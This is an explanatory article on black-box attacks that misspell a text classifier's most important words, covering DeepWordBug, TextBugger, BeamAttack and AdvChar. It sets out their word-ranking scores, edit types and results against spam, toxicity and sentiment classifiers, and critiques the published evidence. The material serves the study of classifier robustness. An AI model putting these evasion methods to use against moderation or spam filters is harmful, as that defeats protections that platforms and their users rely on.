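# Black-box attacks that find and misspell a text classifier's key words: DeepWordBug, TextBugger and their successors

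## What the attacks do and what they assume

A misspelling attack on a text classifier changes the label that the classifier gives a text by altering a few letters, and leaves the text readable. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. Take a classifier that has to judge this review:

> The music is lovely, but the plot is boring.

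Suppose it answers "negative", with a probability of 0.83. An attacker swaps two letters and submits the review again:

> The music is lovely, but the plot is boirng.

The classifier now labels the review "positive" with a probability of 0.71 (the scores are made up). A person reads the two reviews the same way and at most concludes that the reviewer types carelessly.

The second review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. Two attacks set the pattern for producing such texts automatically. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, and *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) followed with TextBugger.

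### What the attacker can see

The target classifier is the model under attack, and a query consists of one text sent to it and the output it returns. The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on what that output contains.

In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's design, parameters or training data, but the model returns a probability for each class. Even a change that doesn't alter the label is therefore informative. If a review still scores 0.82 for "negative" after the attacker removes "music", that word hardly matters, but if removing "boring" lowers the score to 0.31, that word is a good one to attack. In the hard-label setting, the model returns only the predicted class. Most small changes to a text would leave that class the same, so the attacker learns very little from each.

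DeepWordBug and TextBugger both need the classifier's confidence scores. Li and colleagues' threat model for TextBugger allows for an attacker who receives either a prediction or confidence scores. But their black-box procedure uses confidence values to rank sentences, rank words and choose between misspellings, so as written it could not run against a service that returned only labels. Needing scores was not much of a restriction at the time. They cite ParallelDots, a company whose sentiment service returned confidence values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" that summed to 1. Such companies also capped the number of free queries, which was a tighter limit.

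A white-box attacker, by contrast, holds the model itself and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one nudges an input. For a text of *N* words and a classifier with *K* classes, the white-box version of TextBugger computes the Jacobian matrix, which has one entry for each pair of word and class:

J(i, j) = ∂F_j(x) / ∂x_i

Here F_j(x) is the classifier's confidence in class *j* and x_i is the *i*-th word. The entries for the predicted class rank all the words in the text without trial and error. A black-box attacker has to find a substitute for that ranking by sending altered texts and comparing the classifier's outputs.

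### Why nobody can nudge a word

Much of the early work on adversarial examples dealt with images, where an attacker needs little more than the gradient. A pixel is a number on a fine scale of brightness, and nobody notices if it changes by one step. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel, and thousands of these small changes together produce a wrong label.

Words have no such scale, and no word lies a short way from "boring" towards "lovely". The model does convert each word into a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers), so a white-box attacker can compute a gradient and shift the vector slightly. But the shifted vector doesn't correspond to any word, so the attacker must replace it with the nearest one that does. This will be either the original word or a different one, and a nearby vector doesn't guarantee a similar meaning. Li and colleagues point out that in word2vec,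 a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "worst" may be "better", because the two words occur in similar sentences.

The TextBugger paper also adapts two standard image attacks to text. It applies each attack to the word vectors and replaces every shifted vector with its nearest word. On two collections of film reviews and three kinds of model, these hybrids changed the label of between 24% and 41% of the texts, against 80% to 95% for the white-box TextBugger. The comparison somewhat favors TextBugger, since its inventors implemented the rivals. It also does not isolate the cause of the gap, because TextBugger has more kinds of edit to choose from. Still, the gap is wide and appears for every model and both collections.

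Readers can also see misspellings, whereas changes to an image can be too small to notice. Misspelling attacks are therefore designed to keep the text understandable, which requires some measure of how much it has changed.

The usual measure is edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance: the least number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Starting from "boring":

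| Altered word | What happened | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| borng | deletion of "i" | 1 |
| borring | insertion of "r" | 1 |
| boting | substitution of "t" for "r" | 1 |
| boirng | swap of "r" and "i" | 2 |

The swap counts as 2 because swapping is not one of the three permitted operations. It takes two of them, either substituting "i" for "r" and then "r" for "i", or deleting the "r" and inserting it again one place later. (Some other definitions of edit distance count a swap as a single operation.) This matters whenever an attack has a fixed limit on edit distance. The code that Gao and colleagues published has a setting for the number of words to modify, up to 30, and its documentation equates that number with the edit distance. The two are equal only if each edit counts as 1. A limit of 30 allows thirty substitutions but only fifteen swaps.

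A small edit distance does not guarantee that the meaning survives. "Bad" and "rad" are one substitution apart, and a reviewer who calls a film rad has said the opposite. If the altered text really does deserve the new label, the classifier has made no mistake and there is no adversarial example. TextBugger therefore adds a condition on semantic similarity, which its inventors define as the cosine similarity between sentence-encoder vectors of the original and altered texts. (A sentence encoder is a separate model that turns a whole sentence into one vector.) Write *x* for the original text, *y* for its true class and x′ for the altered text. The attack then looks for an x′ such that

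F(x′) ≠ y  and  S(x, x′) ≥ ε

where F(x′) is the predicted class, S is the semantic similarity and ε is a threshold, 0.8 in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Any wrong class will do. They note that one could adapt the method to force a particular class, but they did not test that.

### Why one misspelled word can be enough

The review at the top changed its label after a single swap because of the way many classifiers of that period took in text. A word-level model has a vocabulary, a fixed list of words drawn up before training, and each word on the list has a number and a vector of its own. The model looks up every word of an incoming text and discards the spelling. Whatever is missing from the list becomes the unknown token, a single symbol that stands for every word outside the vocabulary. With invented numbers, and with 1 as the number of the unknown token, the two reviews come out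 like this:

```
the music is lovely but the plot is boring
 2   341   9  1207   31  2   288  9  902

the music is lovely but the plot is boirng
 2   341   9  1207   31  2   288  9   1
```

A person sees that two letters have changed places. The model loses the strongest negative word in the review, because an all-purpose symbol replaces it. "Lovely" is still there, so the prediction shifts toward positive. The lookup matches only exact spellings, so "boirng" is no closer to entry 902 than "xqzzvk" would be. Even changing a letter to a capital can be enough. In one film review that Li and colleagues altered to fool a convolutional network, one of the six edits only changed "no" to "No", and they suspect that the word vectors treated the two forms as different words.

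When an attacker randomly edits a fairly long word, the result is almost always a string outside the model's vocabulary. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, six-letter strings, while a vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of words of all lengths. An edit can occasionally produce another word in the vocabulary. For example, removing the "o" from "boring" gives "bring".

### The pattern the attacks share

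An attack that exploits this has to rank the words of the text, alter the ones at the top and check the label. For the review above, the attacker could send it once as it stands and then nine more times, each time with one word left out. The drop in the probability of "negative" is the importance score of the missing word, and "boring" comes first. The attacker misspells it and sends the result. If the label has not changed, the next word on the list gets the same treatment, until the label flips or the text has drifted too far from the original. (DeepWordBug and TextBugger differ in how they compute the scores, in which edits they try and in when they check.)

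The attacks succeed mostly because they rank words by importance and alter the top ones. As a baseline, Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in each film review, which changed the label of fewer than 3% of the reviews on every model they tried. Most words in a review have little effect on the label, so altering a few at random usually leaves it unchanged.

The attacks rank words by what happens when each one is removed, but then misspell the chosen words instead of removing them. This assumes that a misspelling affects the model roughly as a deletion would. That is a fair approximation for a word-level model with an unknown token, but much less clearly true for a model that can still get information from the fragments of "boirng".

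### Where the pattern came from

People were misspelling words to get past text classifiers long before those classifiers used neural networks. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported an MIT talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a spam filter, on how spammers disguised words with spellings such as "V1agra", which most recipients understand but simple word-blocking software might miss. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) catalogued such tricks, including splitting words with spaces and substituting letters, and compared the spammer's task to getting a black box to produce a particular output. It also explained why the simple tricks mostly failed. The odd spellings occur only in spam, so a filter that learns from incoming mail can use them as evidence of spam. A word-level neural classifier with a fixed vocabulary loses that defence because it maps "V1agra" and an accidental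 typo to the same unknown token.

Probing a filter with queries dates from the same years. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, had unrealistically given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier. In Lowd and Meek's companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the attacker learns only whether the filter labels a message spam, an early case of the hard-label setting. The attack starts from a legitimate message and changes it word by word into a known spam message until the filter's verdict flips. This yields two messages that differ by one word and lie on either side of the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is only just spam. Any word that changes the verdict to "legitimate" is a good word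 that the attacker can append to future spam. Thirty words found this way got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, whereas attackers who chose words without feedback needed up to 150.

So an attacker can learn which words matter from labels alone, after first finding the boundary. Those filters were an easy case because each gave every word a fixed weight and added the weights up, so a good word was good in any message. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so an attacker has to rank the words afresh for every text.

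The method for finding a classifier's key words came from research on interpretability rather than on attacks. To explain a network's decisions, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one piece of the input at a time, such as a word, and measured its importance by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In a sentiment model trained on film reviews, words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" ranked as most important. Some words had negative importance, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. One was "skip", in a review that advised readers to skip work and see the film.

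Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every combination is impractical for all but very short texts, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the words. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of words erased if the label flipped, and 0 otherwise. This method is very close to an attack, and they discuss its relation to adversarial examples in a footnote. It differs from an attack because erasing words can change a person's judgment as well as the classifier's. If "boring" is removed from the film review, a person would also call the rest positive, so the classifier is right both times. Misspelling "boring" has much the same effect on a word-level model, but a person can still recognize the word and see that the review is negative.

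Attacks on neural text models appeared in 2016 and 2017, and most needed either the model's gradients or manual work. Li, Ji and colleagues review them. Papernot and colleagues used gradients to replace words until the label changed, but the replacements damaged the meaning. Samanta and Mehta also used gradients to find the important words, then altered them with hand-made rules, synonyms and typos. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses gradients to determine which token to replace and what to replace it with. Jia and Liang misled reading-comprehension systems with distracting sentences that people had to edit by hand. Belinkov and Bisk showed, without using gradients, that keyboard typos disrupt character-level translation systems, and Hosseini and colleagues found that spaces or dots inside words could change the scores of Perspective, Google's toxicity service.

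DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues presented at the 2018 IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops, needs no gradients or hand-made word lists. It scores words using only the target classifier's outputs, then makes simple letter changes to the highest-scoring ones. The TextBugger paper, presented at the 2019 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, criticizes DeepWordBug as too slow for practical use. TextBugger finds the important sentences first, then the important words. For each word, it tries several slightly altered versions, called bugs, and keeps the one that lowers the target's confidence most. The paper also tests the attack on commercial services, whereas most earlier work had tested only models that the researchers had built themselves.

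Both attacks have since become off-the-shelf tests. The DeepWordBug code page now directs users to TextAttack, a Python library that builds attacks from a search method, a goal, transformations and constraints. TextAttack's documentation includes TextBugger as a ready-made recipe.

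## How the attacks rank words by importance

DeepWordBug offers four importance scores, which compare the classifier's outputs with and without a word in different ways. TextBugger uses a fifth score and sorts a text's sentences before scoring any words.

In the formulas below, x_1 to x_n are the words of the text, and F(…) is the probability the target classifier gives to the class it originally predicted when given only the words in the brackets. Words with higher scores support that prediction more, and the attack alters them earlier.

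### DeepWordBug's four scores

Replace-1 puts the unknown token in place of one word and leaves the other words alone. With x′_i for the unknown token at position i:

R1S(x_i) = F(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_1, …, x′_i, …, x_n)

An attacker who doesn't know the vocabulary can get the same effect by replacing the word with a nonsense string. This kind of score, the change in probability when a single word is replaced or deleted, is called a leave-one-out score.

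The other three scores of Gao and colleagues also cut off part of the text. The Temporal Head Score measures what a word adds to the words before it:

THS(x_i) = F(x_1, …, x_i) − F(x_1, …, x_{i−1})

This ignores everything that comes later, although later words often matter for the label. The Temporal Tail Score therefore measures what the word adds to the words after it:

TTS(x_i) = F(x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

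The Combined Score adds the two, with a number λ that sets the weight of the tail:

CS(x_i) = THS(x_i) + λ · TTS(x_i)

(The pseudocode in an early version of the paper subtracts the two terms of the tail score in the opposite order. That is presumably a slip, because it would rank the most helpful words last.)

Gao and colleagues say the head score takes little computation because a recurrent network can produce it for every word in one pass. Such a network reads a text from left to right, updates an internal state after each word, and uses its last layer to turn the final state into class probabilities. Someone with direct access to the network can apply that layer to the state after each word, which gives every value the formula needs.

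But an API returns only the result for the final state. A black-box attacker has to send each beginning of the text as a separate query, so the head score takes no fewer queries than Replace-1. The shortcut doesn't help with the tail score either, because every ending starts at a different word and the network has to process each one from scratch. It also fails for a bidirectional network, which reads the text from right to left as well and has to restart that second reading for every beginning of the text.

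### TextBugger's deletion score and its sentence step

TextBugger deletes the word and closes the gap. Li and colleagues define the importance of the word w_j, with y as the class, as

C(w_j) = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_{j−1}, w_{j+1}, …, w_m)

This is nearly Replace-1, except that a deletion leaves no unknown token behind and a misspelling does.

Before scoring any words, TextBugger decides which sentences to attack. Li and colleagues argue that most sentences in a review state facts and that the opinion depends on only a few. The attack splits the text into sentences and sends each sentence s_i to the classifier on its own. It drops every sentence that gets a different label from the whole text, and sorts the rest by the confidence F_y(s_i), highest first. Take this review, which the classifier labels negative:

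> I saw this film on a Tuesday. The music is lovely. The plot is boring. The ending makes no sense.

Suppose the four sentences, sent separately, score 0.48, 0.06, 0.93 and 0.88 for "negative". The classifier labels the first two positive, so the attack skips them. It starts with the sentence about the plot and moves on to the one about the ending if necessary. "The music is lovely" already counts against the negative label, so damaging it would only help the classifier keep that label.

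The filter can go wrong when a sentence depends on its neighbours. If the review continued "So is everything else", that sentence would be negative in context, but a classifier might well label it positive on its own, and the attack would then never alter it. The filter also does nothing for a text of one sentence.

In the published procedure, TextBugger also works through all the words of the top-ranked sentence before it turns to the second, even if the second contains more important words. In this review it would alter "The" and "is" in the sentence about the plot before it reached "no sense". Each of those edits reduces the text's semantic similarity to the original, and the attack fails once the similarity falls to the threshold. A single ranking of all the words in the text would avoid this, but the attacker would have to score every word first.

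### Words that back each other up

Leave-one-out scores have a more general weakness, which shows up even in a short sentence:

> The acting was dull and lifeless.

Suppose the classifier gives this text a probability of 0.95 for "negative". Deleting "lifeless" lowers the probability to 0.80, deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.85, and deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.94. Deleting any other word leaves it at 0.95. The deletion scores are therefore 0.15 for "lifeless", 0.10 for "dull", 0.01 for "acting" and zero for the rest. If these scores measured each word's full contribution, damaging both adjectives would lower the probability by 0.25. Suppose it actually falls to 0.35, a drop of 0.60.

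Either adjective alone keeps the classifier's confidence fairly high, so removing one lowers it only slightly. In a case like this, Li and colleagues' score measures only what each word adds to the other, although they state that it correctly reflects the importance of words.

Part of the shortfall comes from the probability scale, which compresses changes near 1. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the two single deletions lower the score by 1.56 and 1.21, a total of 2.77, while damaging both adjectives lowers it by 3.56. The joint effect is then 1.3 times the sum of the single effects, compared with 2.4 times in probabilities. The rest of the shortfall comes from the two words reinforcing each other.

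DeepWordBug's truncated scores partly solve the problem, because they measure some words in the absence of others. To work them out, suppose that any part of the sentence without an adjective scores 0.35, as does an empty text. "The acting was dull" scores 0.80, and "lifeless" alone scores 0.85. "Dull and lifeless" scores 0.94. With λ = 1:

| Word | Deletion | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
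| acting | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| lifeless | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The head score for "dull" is 0.45 because it is computed before "lifeless" is added, and the tail score for "lifeless" is 0.50 because it is computed without "dull". Using both scores therefore identifies both adjectives as important. The head scores of all the words always add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the full text and an empty one, here 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and so do the tail scores. Deletion scores need not add up to this difference.

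The choice of score hardly affects the attack on this sentence, because every column of the table ranks the two adjectives above "acting". It could matter in a long review with a dozen negative words. Deleting any one word might then change the probability only in the third decimal place, so the order would depend on small, incidental differences.

Truncation also has drawbacks, because part of a sentence can have a different meaning from the whole. In "The acting was anything but dull", the head score measures the effect of adding "dull" after "anything but", which is fair, but the tail score measures "dull" on its own, where it reads as criticism.

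An attacker could also deal with the problem by rescoring the remaining words after each edit. Once "lifeless" is gone, removing "dull" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, so the importance of "dull" rises from 0.10 to 0.45. DeepWordBug computes its scores only once and then alters the top-ranked words. TextBugger checks the label after each edit but keeps its original ranking.

### DeepWordBug's main experiment

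Gao and colleagues tested their scores on eight collections of texts, including AG's News, a set of short news items on four topics, and the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email. They attacked Word-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads words, and Char-CNN, a convolutional network that reads characters. The attack could make at most 30 edits per text.

Two baselines served for comparison. One edited the text at random places. The other, modelled on the method of Samanta and Mehta, used the model's gradients to select where to edit, which requires access to the model's internals.

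The headline result is that DeepWordBug reduced accuracy by 68% on average for Word-LSTM and by 48% for Char-CNN. These are relative falls:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A model that started at 90% accuracy would therefore end at about 29% after a fall of 68%, and at about 47% after a fall of 48%. Each fall was also achieved with the score that worked best on that model, the Temporal Tail Score for Word-LSTM and Replace-1 for Char-CNN. A black-box attacker doesn't know which kind of model is behind the API, so he wouldn't know which score to pick and could expect a somewhat smaller fall.

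The head score did badly on Char-CNN, probably because that model doesn't process text from left to right. A convolutional network applies filters, each a few characters wide, to all positions at once. On this model DeepWordBug scores single characters instead of words, and cutting the text off after a character removes the neighbours to its right that the filters would have covered along with it. If the text stops at "bori", the model's output shows little about how the "i" affects the classification of "boring". Replace-1 leaves all the neighbours in place, which fits with its better result.

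### How far that evidence goes

The average text in AG's News has 40.6 words. Each edit against Word-LSTM alters one word, so thirty edits misspell about three quarters of an average text. Gao and colleagues report that the model lost only 1.33% of its accuracy when the attack chose the thirty words at random.

It is hard to believe that misspelling thirty random words out of about forty causes only a 1.33% loss. A random choice of thirty includes, on average, 22 of the thirty words that a ranking would pick, and it has roughly a 74% chance of including the most important word. If the ranked attack does great damage and the random one does almost none, about eight words per text must account for the whole difference. News topics are easy to recognize, and a single surviving word such as "striker" may be enough to identify a sports item, but one would still expect a larger loss when only ten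 or eleven words remain intact.

The random baseline may have altered fewer words than its budget allowed. If it could pick the same position more than once, for example, thirty draws would hit only about 21 different words, although that is still half the text. If it could also pick the empty positions that such models add to bring short texts up to a fixed length, it would have hit very few words. This is conjecture, but until someone explains the figure, the AG's News result is weak evidence for the value of ranking.

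Gao and colleagues report inconsistent figures for the gradient baseline on AG's News. They list an accuracy of 90.5% before the attack and 48.5% after it, which is a relative fall of 46.4%. But they give the fall as 10.13%, which would have left the model at about 81.3%. If 48.5% is correct, the gradient baseline's average fall over all eight collections rises from the stated 16.46% to about 21.0%.

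Either average is far below 68%, so the baseline does poorly with or without the error. It is still surprising that an attacker who can see the model's gradients does so much worse than one who can't. One reason may be that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in a word's vector, whereas a misspelling replaces the whole vector with that of the unknown token. But the white-box version of TextBugger also ranks words by gradients, and it succeeded on most film reviews. The two results don't strictly conflict, because TextBugger has a wider choice of edits, but they suggest that the baseline was a weak version of a gradient-based attack.

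Better evidence comes from an earlier version of the DeepWordBug paper. Gao and colleagues altered 20 words per text in IMDB film reviews, which average 216 words, and in Enron emails, which average 149. Twenty words are only about 9% and 13% of these texts. They attacked a one-directional and a bidirectional LSTM, and the method of misspelling was the same for every ranking. The accuracies under attack were:

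| Ranking | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, bidirectional | Enron, LSTM | Enron, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3% | 86.7% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Random order | 84.0% | 84.4% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| Deletion score | 55.3% | 55.0% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Head score | 72.7% | 48.1% | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Tail score | 56.1% | 33.2% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Combined Score | 41.6% | 25.8% | 44.8% | 40.0% |

On the film reviews, misspelling the 20 words with the highest Combined Score lowered the one-directional model's accuracy by 44.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for 20 random words. This is convincing evidence for ranking, because the reviews are long enough for the two selections to differ and nothing else changes. Li and colleagues' random baseline also supports ranking.

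The experiment included a rival attack that picks words at random but uses gradients to choose their replacements. It lowered the one-directional model's accuracy on the film reviews by 19.4 points, to 66.9%. Crude misspellings of well-chosen words lowered it more than twice as much, and Gao and colleagues conclude that choosing the words matters more than choosing the change. The results support that for these reviews, though nobody tried combining ranked words with gradient-chosen replacements.

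The Combined Score was the best of the four in every column, and the deletion score did much worse. This fits the problem that deleting one word may have little effect when other words support the same label. Gao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that deletion ignores the order in which an LSTM processes words. Both explanations could be true. TextBugger later used the deletion score and outperformed DeepWordBug in tests by Li and colleagues, but it also chooses its misspellings more carefully, so this result doesn't show that its ranking is better.

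On the Enron emails, misspelling randomly chosen words lowered accuracy by about 24 points, and choosing words by deletion score lowered it less. The likely cause is the unknown token that replaces a misspelled word. Gao and colleagues found that about 70% of the unknown tokens in the Enron collection occur in spam, so misspelling any word in a legitimate email makes the email look more like spam.

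The deletion score could mislead an attack on a word-level model, which replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same unknown token. Suppose a spam message contains a rare word that is already outside the model's vocabulary. Deleting it makes the message look less like spam, so the word gets a high score. But misspelling it wastes an edit, because the model receives the unknown token before and after. Replace-1 gives the word a score of exactly zero, since it exchanges one unknown token for another. This is a good reason to prefer Replace-1 on word-level models, where it measures precisely the change a misspelling will cause.

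### Rankings from explanation methods

Later attacks went back to interpretability research, the source of the word-removal idea, for better scores.

One such method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many copies of a text, each with a random selection of words missing or replaced, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results:

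F ≈ β_0 + β_1·z_1 + … + β_n·z_n

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present in a copy and 0 otherwise, and the fitted number β_i measures the word's importance. Because many copies lack several words at once, LIME can detect words that provide overlapping evidence for the same label.

For "The acting was dull and lifeless", the probability is 0.95 with both adjectives, 0.85 without "dull", 0.80 without "lifeless" and 0.35 without either. If all four versions count equally, the best fit gives "dull" a weight of 0.275 and "lifeless" a weight of 0.325, which add up to the full drop of 0.60. In practice, LIME counts copies that resemble the original more heavily, which moves the weights closer to the deletion scores.

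*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) uses LIME to rank words for an attack. BeamAttack replaces or removes whole words instead of misspelling them, but it ranks them first, as DeepWordBug does. The alternative to LIME was a leave-one-out score, which is the change in the model's logit (the raw output before conversion into a probability) when a mask symbol replaces a word. Logits don't flatten out near certainty as probabilities do, so this score already removes part of the problem in the example.

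The evidence that LIME ranks words better than the logit score is weak. Fazla and colleagues compared the two rankings on five misinformation tasks with three models each, using 10 to 50 texts for each of the fifteen pairs. LIME did better in three pairs: fact-checking with the language model BERT, and detecting biased news with BERT and with RoBERTa, a related model. They kept the logit score for the other twelve. They also varied several other settings in the same trials, and with so few texts, LIME's better results could be partly luck.

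The BeamAttack paper reports that a lack of computing power prevented full ablation studies, which would have compared results with and without LIME while keeping everything else fixed. BeamAttack changed the label of about 97% of the texts, but that figure reflects the combined effect of the search, the replacement words and the ranking. Human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its altered texts kept their original meaning, so many of its successes don't count as adversarial examples.

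LIME also needs many altered copies of each text, even though Fazla and colleagues cut the number from 5,000 to 500. The fact-checking texts average 47 words, so a leave-one-out score needs about 47 copies and LIME needs more than ten times as many. The gap is smaller for the news articles, which average 314 words, but 500 copies are barely enough to estimate 314 separate weights. Fazla and colleagues acknowledge that the cut may have hurt the word rankings for longer texts, so it is a little odd that two of LIME's three wins came on the news articles.

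If a service explains its decisions, an attacker can get a ranking without computing one. Some systems show the user which words led to a label, for instance by colouring them. Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, built an attack called AdvChar that reads the importance scores off this display. It needs neither gradients nor class probabilities, so it could also work against a service that returns only labels, provided the service explains them. AdvChar first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

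I′(t_i) = (I(t_i) − min I) / (max I − min I)

where t_i is the i-th token and I(t_i) its displayed importance. The rescaling leaves the order unchanged. The attack then replaces a character in the most important token and moves down the list until the label changes.

AdvChar also tries to keep the explanation the same, so that a person who checks it notices nothing. After each edit it compares the order of importance before and after:

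S(x, x′) = ‖order(x) − order(x′)‖ ≤ θ

Here order(x) lists the positions of the tokens from most to least important, and θ is the largest change the attack allows. If an edit exceeds this limit, the attack stops. S is a distance in this formula, so lower values are better, whereas higher values are better for TextBugger's semantic similarity. If the attack on the example succeeded, the display would still highlight "dull" and "lifeless" as the decisive words, but for a positive label.

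Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared AdvChar with TextBugger on seven classifiers, including BERT and GPT-2, and three collections of texts. They used three explanation methods. Besides LIME these were saliency maps, which rely on gradients that the system itself computes, and SHAP, which estimates a word's average contribution over the possible orders in which one could add the words to the text. (DeepWordBug's head and tail scores correspond to two of these orders, from left to right and from right to left.)

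The averages over the seven classifiers work out as follows, with the attack success rate first and the number of altered characters second:

| Attack | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG's News | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69%, 9.0 | 58%, 57 | 47%, 92 |
| AdvChar with SHAP | 65%, 1.9 | 53%, 3.7 | 50%, 3.9 |
| AdvChar with saliency maps | 73%, 2.1 | 69%, 2.1 | 64%, 2.6 |
| AdvChar with LIME | 70%, 1.7 | 75%, 1.8 | 78%, 2.1 |

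AdvChar altered far fewer characters in every case, but its success rates don't support Abdukhamidov and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms TextBugger. With SHAP, it succeeded less often than TextBugger in 11 of the 21 comparisons, and its success rate against BERT on AG's News was 51%, compared with 73% for TextBugger. With LIME, it succeeded more often in 17 of the 21, by wide margins on Yahoo Answers. It also kept the explanations more stable. On SST-2 with SHAP, the overlap between the explanations before and after the attack ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.36 for TextBugger.

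With LIME, AdvChar also needed about 18 queries per text on SST-2, compared with 38 for TextBugger. That count evidently leaves out the hundreds of altered copies of the text that LIME normally classifies to produce an explanation, because the service runs those queries for the attacker.

The ranking may not explain much of the gain, because the two attacks also make different edits. AdvChar inserts characters that look familiar to people but are largely unfamiliar to the model, while TextBugger mostly uses ordinary typos, digits and replacement words. Abdukhamidov and colleagues didn't test TextBugger's edits with AdvChar's ranking, or the reverse. When they briefly retrained three of the models on SST-2 texts with AdvChar's kind of characters inserted at random, its success rate fell to about 25%. The random placement gave the models no information about which words an attacker would choose,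 so much of the attack's strength probably came from the unfamiliar characters.

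## How a small misspelling changes what the model reads

Once the ranking has picked a word, the attack has to damage it. DeepWordBug can swap two adjacent letters, substitute a random letter for one in the word, delete a random letter or insert one. Gao and colleagues give these examples:

| Original | Swap | Substitution | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Taem | Texm | Tem | Tezam |
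| Artist | Artsit | Arxist | Artst | Articst |
| Computer | Comptuer | Computnr | Compter | Comnputer |

In the paper's experiments, DeepWordBug uses one kind of edit per run and picks the letter and position at random. One altered email in the paper contains both a swap ("hte") and a substitution ("woulg"), so the attack can evidently mix them. DeepWordBug doesn't check how a new spelling affects the classifier's output before moving on to the next word.

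TextBugger has five kinds of bug, which Li and colleagues illustrate with words from negative film reviews:

| Bug | foolish | awfully | cliches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted space | f oolish | awfull y | clich es |
| Deletion | folish | awfuly | clichs |
| Swap | fooilsh | awfluly | clcihes |
| Similar character | fo0lish | awfu1ly | c1iches |
| Near-synonym | silly | terribly | cliche |

A similar character either looks like the original letter, such as a zero for an "o", or comes from a neighbouring key, such as "n" for "m". For the near-synonym, TextBugger takes one of the word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word vectors. GloVe, like word2vec, can place opposites close together, so Li and colleagues' claim that this guarantees a similar meaning is too strong.

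TextBugger's deletions and swaps never change a word's first or last letter. It inserts a space only into words of fewer than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real ones. It swaps letters only in words of more than four characters. Only five-letter words, such as "awful", therefore qualify for all five bugs.

The paper's own table includes "f oolish", "awfull y" and "clich es", which break the rule for spaces because the original words have seven letters each. One of the paper's toxicity examples also breaks both conditions on swaps by swapping the last two letters of a four-letter word. It is therefore unclear how strictly the experiments followed the rules.

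### From the spelling to the vector

When a word-level model doesn't find "boirng" in its vocabulary, its later layers receive only the vector of the unknown token. That vector doesn't encode the word's letters, so the model can't use them to infer that the word was probably "boring".

To see how a misspelling can change the label, suppose a classifier gives every word a fixed score and treats the sum as the log-odds of "negative". In "The music is lovely, but the plot is boring", let "boring" score +2.5, "lovely" −1.5 and the other seven words +0.6 together. The total is 1.6, so the probability of "negative" is 0.83. If "boring" is misspelled and becomes an unknown token that scores 0, the total falls to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, so the classifier labels the sentence "positive".

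In this model, misspelling a word *w* lowers the total by

s(w) − s(unknown)

where s is the number attached to each. A neural network doesn't add up fixed numbers, but the misspelling still has two effects on it: the model loses what "boring" contributed and gains whatever the unknown token contributes.

The unknown token's vector is usually learned in training, like any other token's. Names, technical terms, genuine typos and some ordinary words all share it. In one legitimate email that Gao and colleagues print, "objection", "mapping" and "opposed" were all outside the model's vocabulary. Li and colleagues gave words missing from GloVe a random starting vector, with every entry between −0.1 and 0.1. Neither method produces a vector particularly similar to the one for "boring".

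A word-level model therefore reduces many altered texts to very few inputs. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) counted 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" when every word could have one edit that left its first and last letters fixed. Unless an edit happens to produce another word in the vocabulary, a word-level model receives each of the four words as either itself or the unknown token, which makes 2⁴ = 16 different inputs.

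### When the misspelling is also a word

Gao and colleagues call it a collision when a misspelling happens to form another word, and they consider this very unlikely. There are 26⁷ possible seven-letter strings, so with a dictionary of 50,000 words, a random one would be a word at most once in about 160,000 tries.

But an edit starts from a real word, and short words in particular often have many neighbors that differ by one letter. *The Tool for Automatic Analysis of Decoding Ambiguity (TAADA)*, which describes software for measuring how hard words are to read, lists 18 such neighbors for "cat". There are only 75 ways to substitute a letter in "cat" (25 for each position), so a random substitution gives another word at least 24% of the time. At least a dozen of the 100 possible substitutions in "dull" also give words, such as "full", "doll" and "duel".

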